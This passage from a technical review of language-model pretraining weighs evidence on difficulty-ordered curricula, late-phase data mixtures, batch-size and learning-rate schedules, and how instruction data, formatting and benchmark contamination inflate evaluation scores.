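Sorting by word frequency put more GitHub code and Stack Exchange questions early in training, more medical abstracts near the middle and more general web pages late. The other two scores produced different sequences of sources. A gain from any of these orders could therefore come from the difficulty of the text or from when its subject matter appeared, and Elgaar and Amiri say that their experiments can't separate the two.

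The scores also ranked some text strangely. Low-scoring text, which came first in training, tended to contain code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. High-scoring text included repetitive text such as lists of keywords or verbs. Still, all three scores correlated with trained models' loss on each sample (0.62 to 0.76), so they carry some information about how hard a sample is for a model.

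Elgaar and Amiri also measured the gradient noise scale, the total variance of the gradient relative to its squared size:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t)}{\lVert G_t\rVert^2}$$

Here G is the true gradient and Σ the covariance of the batch gradients around it. Random order gave noisier gradients in models of 14 to 70 million parameters, but the differences had narrowed by 410 million. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its accuracy advantage in a small model, so the direction mattered, unlike in the *QuRating* test. But this also reversed the sequence of sources, so the control can't show that difficulty was the cause.

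*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search tasks, reports a rare use of difficulty ordering in a full-scale training run. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the developers presented general text in order of increasing lexical complexity. They found that lexical complexity was a poor measure of difficulty for code and mathematics, where it reflected boilerplate more than depth of reasoning, so they left both out of the sort and interleaved them separately.

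The developers tested the plan on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The loss fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on mathematics but rose by between 0.03 and 0.09 on general benchmarks. On code it fell from 1.99 to 0.81, but the developers evaluated the two models on different samples, so they treat this figure only as an indication of the direction of change. The loss fell on the two kinds of text, mathematics and code, that they had not sorted by complexity.

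### Models learn in a similar order anyway

Another argument for shuffling is that a model trained on shuffled data already learns easy things before hard ones. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as giving the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters. They tested checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, for models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

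The models learned skills in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, extracting facts from a passage, logic, basic world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Composite tasks usually came after their components. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The paper reports 45 pairs, although the nine models it lists form only 36. Two of the models trained on very different mixtures, with Amber's mainly natural language and Crystal's oriented toward code.

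If skills build on one another in this way, the model learns little from a difficult example it sees too early, but a shuffled corpus contains similar examples later on. Easy examples also appear in every batch from the start. The model would then progress from easy to difficult skills without sorting, which may be why sorting helps so little. Elgaar and Amiri's phase analysis is consistent with this. They fitted a five-state statistical model to 14 measurements of the weights over training and found the same sequence of phases under every data order. The order mainly changed how long each phase lasted.

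The evidence for the hypothesis has gaps. Liu and colleagues compared existing models and did not change the order of the data within one model. The consistent order of skills also disappeared when they defined a skill's arrival relative to each model's own best score on the task. With a fixed threshold, skills that are hard for every model arrive late or never, so some of the agreement may reflect how hard the tasks are. Even if models learn skills in the same order, they could learn them at different speeds.

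The trillion-token window also ends well before the late phase of a model such as OLMo 2, so it is an open question what happens to skills that are still weak when a late phase begins.

*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) suggests that a curriculum helps less late in pretraining. In its experiments, a small model trained on nine synthetic tasks for varying lengths of time before a curriculum was applied. With more pretraining, scores on the easier levels of the tasks approached their maximum, leaving less room for a curriculum to improve them.

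### Sorting examples and shifting the mixture

A curriculum orders individual examples over a whole run. This requires a score that ranks every document, and it assumes that the model learns more from a document after seeing easier ones. To shift the mixture at the end, the developer only needs to label each source, shuffle the data within each phase, and change the proportions once or a few times. The expected benefit comes from the amount of curated data and its placement near the end.

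*Accordion* (2026) describes a typical late shift in training data. The model trained on 3 trillion tokens of general data, then on 150 billion with added reasoning data. In the last 450 billion, the share of mathematics, code and reasoning rose again while the learning rate fell. Comparisons between the stages therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

The failure of a curriculum is weak evidence against a late shift, because the two-phase blend of Feng and colleagues beat random order on GSM8K without ranking documents within either phase. A successful late shift also does not support sorting by difficulty. When Luo and colleagues sorted only the second-phase documents in a two-phase run, the score barely changed.

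Sorting a mixed corpus also changes when the model sees each source, so some reported curriculum gains may come from a late shift in the mixture. *Preference Curriculum* fits this reading, because its method gradually changes the proportions of two shuffled pools, and it did better than fully sorting the data by the same score. The order that worked best for Dai and colleagues is also closer to a changing mixture than to a strict sort.

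Maini's result reversed between corpora, which is a warning to developers who copy another team's recipe for the final phase of pretraining. Eguchi and colleagues copied OLMo 2's mixture and got uneven results.

Random order also leaves developers free to choose what data to use, and that choice may matter more than the order. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes, including learning-rate schedules, improved it 3.7-fold. They used fairly small models and ten relatively easy benchmarks, and they did not vary the order of the data.

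Maini's grade-order result could support either claim, because training in grade order ends on grade 7 problems, which are probably the closest of the seven grades to MATH. The gain may come from the whole progression or only from the last stage. A run that shuffled grades 1 to 6 together and kept grade 7 for the end could separate the two explanations. If it matched the full grade order, a late shift in the mixture would explain the gain without a curriculum before it.

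## How much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the schedule

A late phase can raise scores through the data it uses (the composition effect), when the model sees that data (the placement effect), or the learning rate and batch size (the step-size effect). To measure one of these effects, a developer has to hold the other two fixed. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness did this for placement by testing one code-rich blend at ten different positions in a run.

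The composition effect is harder to isolate, because two different sets of tokens cannot have the same order. Researchers usually replace one block of text with another of equal length at the same point in training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), for example, every model trained on 128 billion tokens. Some switched partway to a new mixture, such as code or mathematics, while the control continued on C4, a general web corpus.

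A swap of this kind does not show whether the new tokens would have helped just as much if spread over the whole run, so the measured gain combines the effect of the tokens with the effect of their position. A complete answer takes six runs, with curated data absent, spread evenly or placed last, each with both a constant and a falling learning rate. The FineMath study ran the four that include mathematics and compared them by loss. Studies that report benchmark scores usually include only two or three of the six.

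### Curated data in place of general data

Zhu and colleagues changed the training data for an entire late phase of pretraining, using the 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on which they developed Drop-Stable-Rampup. Every run started from the checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens and trained on 108 billion more. Some runs continued on the general corpus, while others used question-and-answer pairs, worked solutions, step-by-step proofs and filtered code.

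The first two columns of scores below come from runs with a constant batch of 4,096 sequences. The third comes from Drop-Stable-Rampup, which had the best average. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval.

| Test | General data | Curated data | Curated data, best schedule | Gain from the data | Further gain from the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.56 | 61.74 | 69.82 | 34.2 | 8.1 |
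| MATH | 9.20 | 30.48 | 39.66 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 20.12 | 41.46 | 49.39 | 21.3 | 7.9 |
| MMLU | 54.29 | 64.90 | 67.27 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Average of 14 tests | 32.60 | 46.68 | 51.46 | 14.1 | 4.8 |

By this arithmetic, the data accounts for about four fifths of the gain on GSM8K and three quarters of the gain in the average score. The schedule's share is largest on MATH, at 30%.

The curated corpus is closer to the tests in format as well as in subject. Zhu and colleagues describe it as "tightly aligned in both format and distribution" with them. Some of the 34 points on GSM8K may therefore come from practice with the question-and-answer format. That practice was also the only thing that changed when the Index team added 7% instruction data and more than doubled its model's GSM8K score.

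Drop-Stable-Rampup also differs from the constant-batch runs in more than batch size. It takes about 3.5 times as many steps and lowers the learning rate at the end. Zhu and colleagues describe the batch size of the constant-batch runs but not whether or how the learning rate changes.

A WSD run on the same curated data helps separate the effect of learning-rate decay from that of batch size. It kept the batch at 4,096, held the learning rate constant for 72 billion tokens and lowered it over the last 36 billion, scoring 65.59 on GSM8K and 49.76 on average. If the constant-batch run also kept its learning rate constant, the decay alone added 3.9 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on average, and the changes in batch size added another 4.2 and 1.7. Decay would then account for nearly two thirds of the best schedule's gain in average score.

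### When the two gains overlap

How much of the gain is attributed to the data and how much to the schedule depends on which change is counted first. Zhu and colleagues ran three batch-size schedules on both corpora, which shows this dependence. The table gives GSM8K scores for two of the schedules. One keeps the batch size at 4,096, and the other drops it to 1,024 when the late phase begins and then raises it in steps to 8,192.

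| Data for the last 108 billion tokens | Constant batch | Drop, then growth |
|---|---|---|
| General | 27.56 | 26.64 |
| Curated | 61.74 | 66.74 |

The drop lost 0.9 points on general data and gained 5.0 on curated data. Put the other way, the curated data was worth 34.2 points with a constant batch and 40.1 with the changing one. The interaction is the part of the total that appears only when both changes are present:

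$$66.74 - 61.74 - 26.64 + 27.56 = 5.92$$

These 5.9 points come from the data and the schedule together. Averaging the two possible calculations credits the data with 37.1 of the 39.2 points and the schedule with 2.0. The data contributes far more in both calculations, and the schedule adds five points only if the model already has the curated data.

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 65 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 0.9-point loss on general data could easily be chance. Scores on smaller tests are noisier. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so Drop-Stable-Rampup's 2.4-point lead over WSD on that test is a difference of four programs.

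The lead over WSD also varied with the kind of test, from 4.2 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH to 0.7 on MMLU and 0.2 on C-Eval. On BigCodeBench, which tests the use of programming libraries, Drop-Stable-Rampup scored 1.4 points below the cosine schedule.

Zhu and colleagues tracked the scores through the phase to explain these differences. While the batch was small, Drop-Stable-Rampup matched WSD on GSM8K and HumanEval+, then pulled ahead as the noise fell. On CMMLU, the Chinese exam test, it fell well behind, partly recovered, and then overtook WSD by one point. They infer that the extra steps improved multi-step problem solving but that gradient noise hid the improvement at first, much as a high learning rate hides progress along the river valley. They had predicted two such groups of tasks, but they assigned the benchmarks to them after seeing the curves.

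### Is it just more updates?

A smaller batch gives more steps for the same number of tokens, so the extra steps might explain the whole gain from the schedule. Zhu and colleagues checked this with a constant batch of 2,048. The table lists all the schedules they tested on the curated data.

| Schedule | Steps | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant batch of 4,096 | 3,200 | 61.74 | 30.48 | 46.68 |
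| Constant batch of 2,048 | 6,400 | 61.28 | 33.54 | 46.94 |
| Batch grows from 4,096 to 8,192 | 2,300 | 61.89 | 32.22 | 47.71 |
| Batch drops to 1,024, then grows to 8,192 | 4,300 | 66.74 | 36.08 | 49.07 |
| Batch of 4,096, cosine decay | 3,200 | 62.97 | 33.98 | 48.48 |
| Batch of 4,096, WSD | 3,200 | 65.59 | 36.86 | 49.76 |
| Drop-Stable-Rampup | 11,200 | 69.82 | 39.66 | 51.46 |

Using the smaller constant batch doubled the number of steps but left the average almost unchanged. The run with the fewest steps did better than both constant-batch runs, so taking more steps is not enough by itself to improve results.

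The control is weaker than it looks, though, because the 2,048 run also ended with more noise. At the same learning rate, the ratio of learning rate to batch size in its last updates was four times that of a run ending at 8,192. The natural comparison for Drop-Stable-Rampup is a small constant batch with an ordinary WSD decay, which would combine many steps with less noise at the end. Zhu and colleagues did not run it, so they cannot separate the effect of when the small batches are used from the benefit of taking more steps before a decay.

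### The same tokens in the same order

Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment that isolates the step-size effect more strictly and uses public data. They pretrained two models, one with 600 million parameters and one with the same mixture-of-experts design as before, on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value. They then trained each model on another 30 billion tokens, half of them Python code rewritten by a language model and half mathematical web pages.

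For each model, four runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, data order, random seed and evaluation. Only the learning rates and batch sizes differed.

| Schedule for the last 30 billion tokens | Mixture-of-experts: GSM8K | MATH | Average | 600M: GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay throughout | 27.87 | 7.46 | 20.93 | 6.70 | 4.26 | 14.19 |
| WSD, decay from the first token | 27.41 | 7.88 | 21.45 | 5.77 | 3.62 | 14.17 |
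| WSD, decay over the last third | 32.41 | 10.68 | 23.44 | 7.78 | 4.70 | 15.22 |
| Drop-Stable-Rampup | 41.19 | 17.40 | 28.69 | 16.32 | 5.64 | 18.49 |

For the larger model, GSM8K scores ranged from 27.41 to 41.19, with the cosine run near the bottom at 27.87. The runs saw identical text, so the whole gap of nearly 14 points is a step-size effect. The two WSD runs also had the same batch size and number of steps. Waiting until the last third to lower the learning rate gained 5.0 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on average, which supports the FineMath study's advice to start the decay well after the mathematics data is introduced.

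The better schedule helped the model with more than mathematics. On ARC's harder science questions, the mixture-of-experts model scored 36.0 with the later WSD decay and 49.5 with Drop-Stable-Rampup, although the late mixture contained no science exams.

The choice of schedule affected GSM8K more in the public test than in the 108-billion-token experiment. Cosine decay trailed Drop-Stable-Rampup by 13.3 points in the public test and by 6.9 in the larger experiment. The public test's shorter phase may explain the difference. At a constant batch of 4,096 sequences, its 30 billion tokens give only about 900 steps, which leaves the model little time to learn from the new text. Drop-Stable-Rampup roughly doubled the number of steps. If so, the schedule should matter most in short late phases with large batches.

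These runs can't show how much of the gain comes from the data, because none of them continued on FineWeb-Edu. They also used the same number of tokens but not the same training time. Drop-Stable-Rampup took 1.11 times as long as a constant-batch run for the larger model and 1.23 times as long for the smaller one. Each schedule was run once, with one seed, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the top of the ranking was the same in two architectures.

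### When curated data fails to help

If schedule and data interact, a developer who tests good data only with a poor schedule could wrongly conclude that the data is useless. Li and colleagues saw a hint of this in their Index experiments, where extra curated data in the last 10% of training helped under WSD but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule.

Their explanation, that the learning rate is too low at the end of a cosine schedule, fits a rough calculation. If the rate falls to a tenth of its peak, as in a related comparison by Li and colleagues, the last 10% of steps receives about 2% of the summed learning rate under a cosine schedule and about 6% under WSD with a linear decay. The curated text therefore moved the weights roughly a third as far under cosine, while still replacing general text that the model would otherwise have trained on. Luo and colleagues compared data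 orders and did not find the same difference between cosine and WSD.

The result is weak evidence about reasoning because the average leaves out GSM8K and HumanEval. Li and colleagues do not give the model's size. Their best run averaged 38.10, while the released Index model without instruction data averaged 50.61 on the same six tests, so the experiment probably used a much smaller model or a shorter run. The gap between the two cosine runs was also small enough to be noise.

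### One cooldown, different mixtures

Other teams have held the schedule fixed and changed only the data mixture used late in training. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, did this while training an 8-billion-parameter model. The team ran short cooldowns (phases with a falling learning rate) from a partly trained checkpoint. The control run used the ordinary pretraining mixture, and the others replaced 30% of it with a supposedly better source, such as arXiv papers or Wikipedia.

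The better sources lowered the loss on similar held-out text but did not raise task scores above the control. Without the control, the team would have credited the new data with any gain from the cooldown itself. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also reports "No major improvement compared to control" for cooldowns on Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange text that the project had converted to a cleaner format.

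Scores rose above the control only when Marin added Flan, a collection of instruction tasks. The best mixture was 70% ordinary data, 15% Flan and 15% from a better source. Using Flan for the full 30% did worse than the control. The team's explanation is that the web contains many exam-style questions, which help a model follow the examples in a prompt, while papers and encyclopedia articles contain few. On this account, replacing a third of the web text removes some of these questions, and a little Flan makes up for the loss.

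Marin's 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.9 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K after its first full cooldown. Marin then continued training at the same low learning rate and added the synthetic mathematics from OLMo 2's Dolmino mixture, and the score rose to 61.1. The rate was no longer falling, so its decay cannot explain this gain. However, some of the gain may come from leaked questions, because Marin found GSM8K contamination in a stored copy of Dolmino while later training a 32-billion-parameter model.

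*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison for Steerling-8B. From one checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens, the developers ran four late phases of 10 billion tokens, each with a different data mixture. The mixture heaviest in mathematics raised the GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.1 and had the best overall average, but most of its lead came from two benchmarks, and it lagged on the rest. A mixture of code alone had the highest HumanEval score but trailed well behind on the other benchmarks. For the final run of 150 billion tokens, the developers chose a broader mixture with extra code.

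When the schedule is fixed, the choice of training data determines which benchmark scores change. The average across benchmarks therefore depends on how many of them match the data mixture used in the final phase, and so does any single estimate of the share of the gain that comes from data.

### Data against model recipes

Patel and Han compared the gains from data and from model recipes, which is a broader comparison than data against schedule. They found a 12-fold gain from newer data and a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.5 times and 1.24 times a year. A recipe also includes the architecture and the optimiser, so the recipe gain does not measure the effect of the learning-rate schedule alone.

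Patel and Han also checked whether the gains from better data and better recipes depend on each other. They trained every combination of seven datasets and seven recipes at one budget and fitted a model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed amount to the score. This model explained 88% of the variation in scores, leaving 12% for interactions and noise. At this level of detail, better data helps about as much under an old recipe as under a new one.

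That seems to conflict with the interactions in the late-phase experiments, but the settings differ. Patel and Han trained each model on one corpus from start to finish, so no run had a separate late phase, and they did not test the order of the data. The differences between their schedules affected all of the text alike, whereas the schedule in a late phase determines how strongly the model learns from one part of the corpus.

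Their result may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have less capacity for poor text, while larger models can absorb more text of every kind. The ten benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions, so they would miss much of what a late phase adds in mathematics and code.

### The run that most studies leave out

Zhu and colleagues, the Index team, Marin and the Steerling developers all swapped data in a late phase, but none ran a control with the curated tokens spread evenly over all of pretraining. In the experiment with 108 billion curated tokens, those tokens would have made up about 8% of every batch from the start. The control was presumably left out because it requires a new run of 1.3 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as one late phase, which can branch from an existing checkpoint.

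Feng and colleagues ran this control as their random-order baseline. Placement accounts for 39% to 46% of the total gain over sources in their natural proportions on word problems, depending on the length of the second phase, but only 16% to 23% on the average of all tasks.

The learning rate in those runs followed a cosine schedule, so the last 40% of steps received roughly a tenth of the summed learning rate. Late placement still helped on GSM8K despite the low learning rate.

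The most direct test of an even spread is a more recent study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Every run used the same number of tokens from each subject, the same learning-rate schedule and the same optimisers.

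| Arrangement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, mathematics last | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics first, knowledge last | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Both mixed evenly | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Both mixed evenly, mathematics loss counted double | 32.27 | 38.59 |

Putting the mathematics data last raised the GSM8K score by 9.0 points over even mixing and lowered the MMLU score by 2.0. When the mathematics came first, the model reached 18.5 on GSM8K by the end of that data, then lost nearly all of that ability. Placement therefore does affect performance on word problems, by about as much as Feng and colleagues measured.

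The last row complicates the case for late placement. The tokens stayed evenly mixed, but the researchers multiplied the loss on mathematics by two once the learning rate had finished warming up. GSM8K rose by 10.9 points over plain mixing, and MMLU rose slightly as well. In plain gradient descent, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i m_i\,w_i\,g_i$$

where m_i is the share of the batch from subject i, g_i is its average gradient and w_i is the weight on its loss. Doubling w_i has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that subject alone. Adding more of the subject's tokens would also raise its influence, but it would use up more of the scarce data and displace other text.

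Part of what a late phase achieves may therefore come from giving the curated data more influence on the final weights, which a developer can also do directly by reweighting. This fits Luo and colleagues' view of the learning rate as a weight on each example. The reweighted run beat the staged one by only 2 points on GSM8K, about the difference expected from chance in single runs. Its advantage was clearer on MMLU, where it scored 2.8 points higher because the model never stopped training on knowledge text.

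Finding the best fixed weight takes a separate run for each candidate, so the researchers also devised a rule that sets the weights during training. Each subject's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its recent loss, scaled so that the average weight stays at 1. In the same 30-billion-token test, the rule gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of knowledge text, which implies that the loss per token was roughly five times as high on knowledge text. The model scored 32.24 on MMLU and 39.80 on GSM8K, close to the scores with the best fixed weight.

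In a larger test with 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, the reweighting rule added 17.1 points on GSM8K, 9.0 on MATH and 6.7 on HumanEval over an even mixture of the same data. *Beyond Data Schedule* compares the rule only with even mixing at this length, so it is unclear whether reweighting would still do as well as a late phase.

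## Whether higher benchmark scores show better reasoning

Most of the evidence for late phases is higher benchmark scores, but many late mixtures contain text that resembles the benchmarks. The Index experiments show that even a small amount of such text can raise scores considerably. Li and colleagues compared two short decay runs that were identical except that one included 7% instruction data. They also released two full models that differ in the same way, Index-1.9B with instruction data and Index-1.9B-Pure without it.

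| Test | Short run, no instruction data | Short run, 7% instruction data | Index-1.9B-Pure | Index-1.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | 12.59 | 28.20 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 | 12.2 | 18.9 |
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | 46.24 | 52.53 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 43.61 | 52.41 | 46.53 | 57.01 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 42.35 | 49.79 | 45.19 | 52.79 |
| ARC, harder set | 42.75 | 59.57 | 41.97 | 65.15 |
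| ARC, easier set | 61.61 | 78.86 | 61.10 | 81.35 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | 62.63 | 80.69 |

GSM8K scores more than doubled in both pairs. The HumanEval gain in the short runs was only ten programs out of 164, but the gain in the released pair was similar. These differences are large enough to change how a model ranks against larger ones. On the average of the six multiple-choice tests, Index-1.9B-Pure scores 50.61, about level with Llama 2 7B (50.79), while Index-1.9B scores 64.92 and beats Llama 2 13B (57.51). Li and colleagues conclude that instruction data inflates scores, and they released both models so that readers can account for the effect.

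HellaSwag scores fell by 5.4 points in the short runs but rose by 18.1 in the released pair. The scoring method may be responsible for the difference. Li and colleagues scored such tests by both the text of each option and its letter, and reported the higher result. A model that has learned to answer with a letter could score much higher under this rule. The fall in the short runs is therefore weak evidence that instruction data harms common sense.

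The short runs differed only in their instruction data, so that data caused the gains. It may have improved the model's multi-step reasoning, taught it the format of test questions and answers, or included the test questions themselves (contamination). In the simplest case, each of these would produce a different pattern of results on new questions.

| Cause of the gain | Published test questions | New questions, same format | New questions, different format |
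|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | higher | no change | no change |
| Familiarity with the format | higher | higher | no change |
| Better reasoning | higher | higher | higher |

Li and colleagues used only published questions, so their runs cannot separate these causes. Instruction data added 7 to 9 points on MMLU and the Chinese exams, where the prompt included five example questions, and 17 points on both ARC sets, where it included none. Format familiarity could explain this difference, because examples in the prompt already show the model what an answer looks like. But the tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

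### Learning the form of an answer

A model can solve a problem and still score zero if the scoring program can't extract its answer. In one experiment for *Olmo 3*, Ai2 trained models on the same instruction data with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model trained with the markers printed them in its answers, which disrupted answer extraction. It scored 0 on GSM8K, while the model trained without them scored 49.43. When Ai2 wrote the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02.

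Droste and colleagues had a similar problem with Soofi S, their German-English model. Their test settings stopped the model at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, which cut off long solutions before the final answer. With these settings, Soofi S scored 9.8 on a set of 500 MATH problems. When they removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 79.4.

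A model can also learn a format from late data without changing much else. Ai2 had a language model rewrite posts from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions in seven layouts. Adding these questions to a microanneal that had used only web text raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 and ARC from 78.1 to 80.7. Scores fell from 53.4 to 52.5 on questions with free-form answers and from 22.4 to 21.2 on GSM8K. If the model had mainly learned facts from the posts, its free-form answers should have improved too.

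Instruction data in the late phase can be worth including even if it only teaches the model the format. A base model that works through a problem and states a clear answer is more useful than one that moves on to another question. A developer can also argue that the score before the late phase understated what the model could do, and that the later score is more accurate. But if so, the model could already solve many of the problems, and the gain is not evidence that late data improved its reasoning.

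The reply also suggests a fairer comparison, in which every mixture teaches the format and only the rest of the data varies. Ai2 came close to this when it removed instruction data and reasoning traces from one of its 100-billion-token mixtures, keeping the total length the same and leaving in some question-and-answer text. Removing them lowered the average mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1 and the code score from 24.4 to 23.3. These differences are much smaller than the gains in the Index runs, perhaps because the model had already learned the format from other sources. The reasoning traces may also have taught some actual reasoning, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the instruction data.

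### The GPQA leak in Soofi S

Contamination is harder to spot than a formatting error. The late mixture for Soofi S included QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased benchmark questions in English and German that made up about 0.05% of the pool. Droste and colleagues meant it to contain only the training questions of 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, members of the public found paraphrased questions in it from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

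GPQA has no training questions, but its creators publish the whole test under the default label "train". The Soofi pipeline chose data by label, so the test questions ended up in the training data. An audit found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Droste and colleagues had not reported scores on those three benchmarks, but they disclosed the mistake so that nobody would misread other people's results for Soofi S.

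During the late phase, the score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the mixture. HumanEval gained 18.3 points over the same period and the science and mathematics part of MMLU gained 9.0, so the GPQA gain did not look unusual. Droste and colleagues report no run without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how much of the 11.1-point gain came from the leak. They removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison.

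Training on test questions does not always raise a benchmark score. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K test questions in its first late phase because the stored copy of Dolmino contained them, but it scored only 54.71 on GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The standard test prompt includes GSM8K's original solutions, which mark each calculation with special tags, while the leaked copy had no tags. According to Marin, the model had learned the questions without tags and so assigned very low probability to the tagged version. It did much better with a prompt that had no tags.

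Marin repeated the late phase with clean mathematics data and scored 69.1 on GSM8K. The new run also shuffled the data better, and the score on MATH, where Marin suspected no leak, rose from 10.35 to 15.3. The leak is therefore probably not the only reason the GSM8K scores differ.

Ai2 ran a closer comparison for *Olmo 3*, using two versions of the late phase, each 100 billion tokens long, that differed only in whether benchmark text had been removed. Removal lowered the scores on MATH problems and on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension tests. On GSM8K, the model trained without the leaked text scored better, even though that benchmark had leaked completely. The DROP score may have fallen partly because Ai2 also removed over 60,000 of that benchmark's training examples, which are legitimate practice.

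### How decontamination works and what it misses

Most developers look for leaked questions by matching runs of words. The check in *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining corpus, first converts the benchmark text to lower case and drops common words such as "the". It then cuts the text into overlapping runs of 13 words, called 13-grams. It discards runs that come from exam instructions and other boilerplate, along with any that also appear in the benchmark's own training questions, and searches the corpus for the rest.

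Marin also uses exact 13-word matching and deletes every document with a match. This removed 13.66 billion of 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 0.05% (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*).

Ai2's tool saves time by checking only some of the runs in each document. A copied passage of L words contains L − n + 1 runs of n words. If the program checks one run every s words, it is certain to find any exact copy with

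$$L \ge n + s - 1$$

If the tool checked a 13-word run every 13 words, for example, it would find every copy of at least 25 words. After a match, it searches in both directions and counts how many neighbouring runs also match. It removes the document if the count is high enough.

The method took several attempts. The first version missed SQuAD because of a processing error and handled DROP badly because that test asks short questions about long passages. The final version relies mainly on the question and uses the answer and passage as supporting evidence. Ai2 applied it to the late phase and the long-document stage because earlier studies suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. If so, placing data late makes good data more useful but also makes leaked test data more harmful.

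Developers must also decide which benchmark questions to check the training data against. Ai2 removed text that matched any part of each benchmark, including its training questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, adapted the same tool but checked only against test questions for GSM8K and ARC, so text copied from GSM8K's training problems could stay. It removed 88,625 documents, and 84.6% of the matches were with MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro.

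Word matching fails when words are replaced with synonyms, as Tu and colleagues also note. Comparing texts by meaning works better but takes too much computation for trillions of tokens. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured what word matching misses in OLMo 3's data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining and late-phase text, plus all the post-training data, for passages equivalent in content to a test question. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site.

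They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. Ai2's procedure removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

Their definition of a duplicate is broad, though, and includes any training example that teaches the method needed for the test problem. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard programming exercise. Removing every such passage would remove much of the ordinary practice from which a model learns to program. Finding such examples for all of MBPP may mostly show that MBPP tests common exercises.

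For Soofi S, Droste and colleagues now check each source against a list of genuine training sets, which addresses the cause of the leak. They also screen the final mixture for matching runs of words, but this would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions because they were paraphrased and partly in German.

### Synthetic data built from benchmarks

Developers deliberately include some training text that resembles a benchmark. They often ask a language model to write new problems modelled on the benchmark's training questions, as Ai2 did with GSM8K and MATH. For another dataset, Ai2 had a model write questions about Wikipedia passages under rules inspired by the instructions given to the people who wrote reading-comprehension benchmarks. Adding this dataset raised average scores on questions with free-form answers by nearly 2 points, mostly through gains on DROP, SQuAD and a similar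 test.

This practice breaks no rule, because the test questions stay out of the training data. But training and test questions usually share the same writers, style and kind of solution, so the test contains little that is new to a model trained on thousands of close imitations. Decontamination does not remove these imitations, because they share few exact phrases with the test questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how far the benefits of such practice extend to other questions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, with worked answers from a stronger model. On the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%. On True Detective, a related test of mystery stories, accuracy hardly changed. They call this shallow generalisation,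 meaning a gain that extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. However, the model scored close to chance on True Detective throughout, so a real improvement might not have shown up in its scores.

For code, by contrast, training on rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP and from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on rewritten problems from one benchmark can therefore improve scores on another, at least when both require short Python functions.

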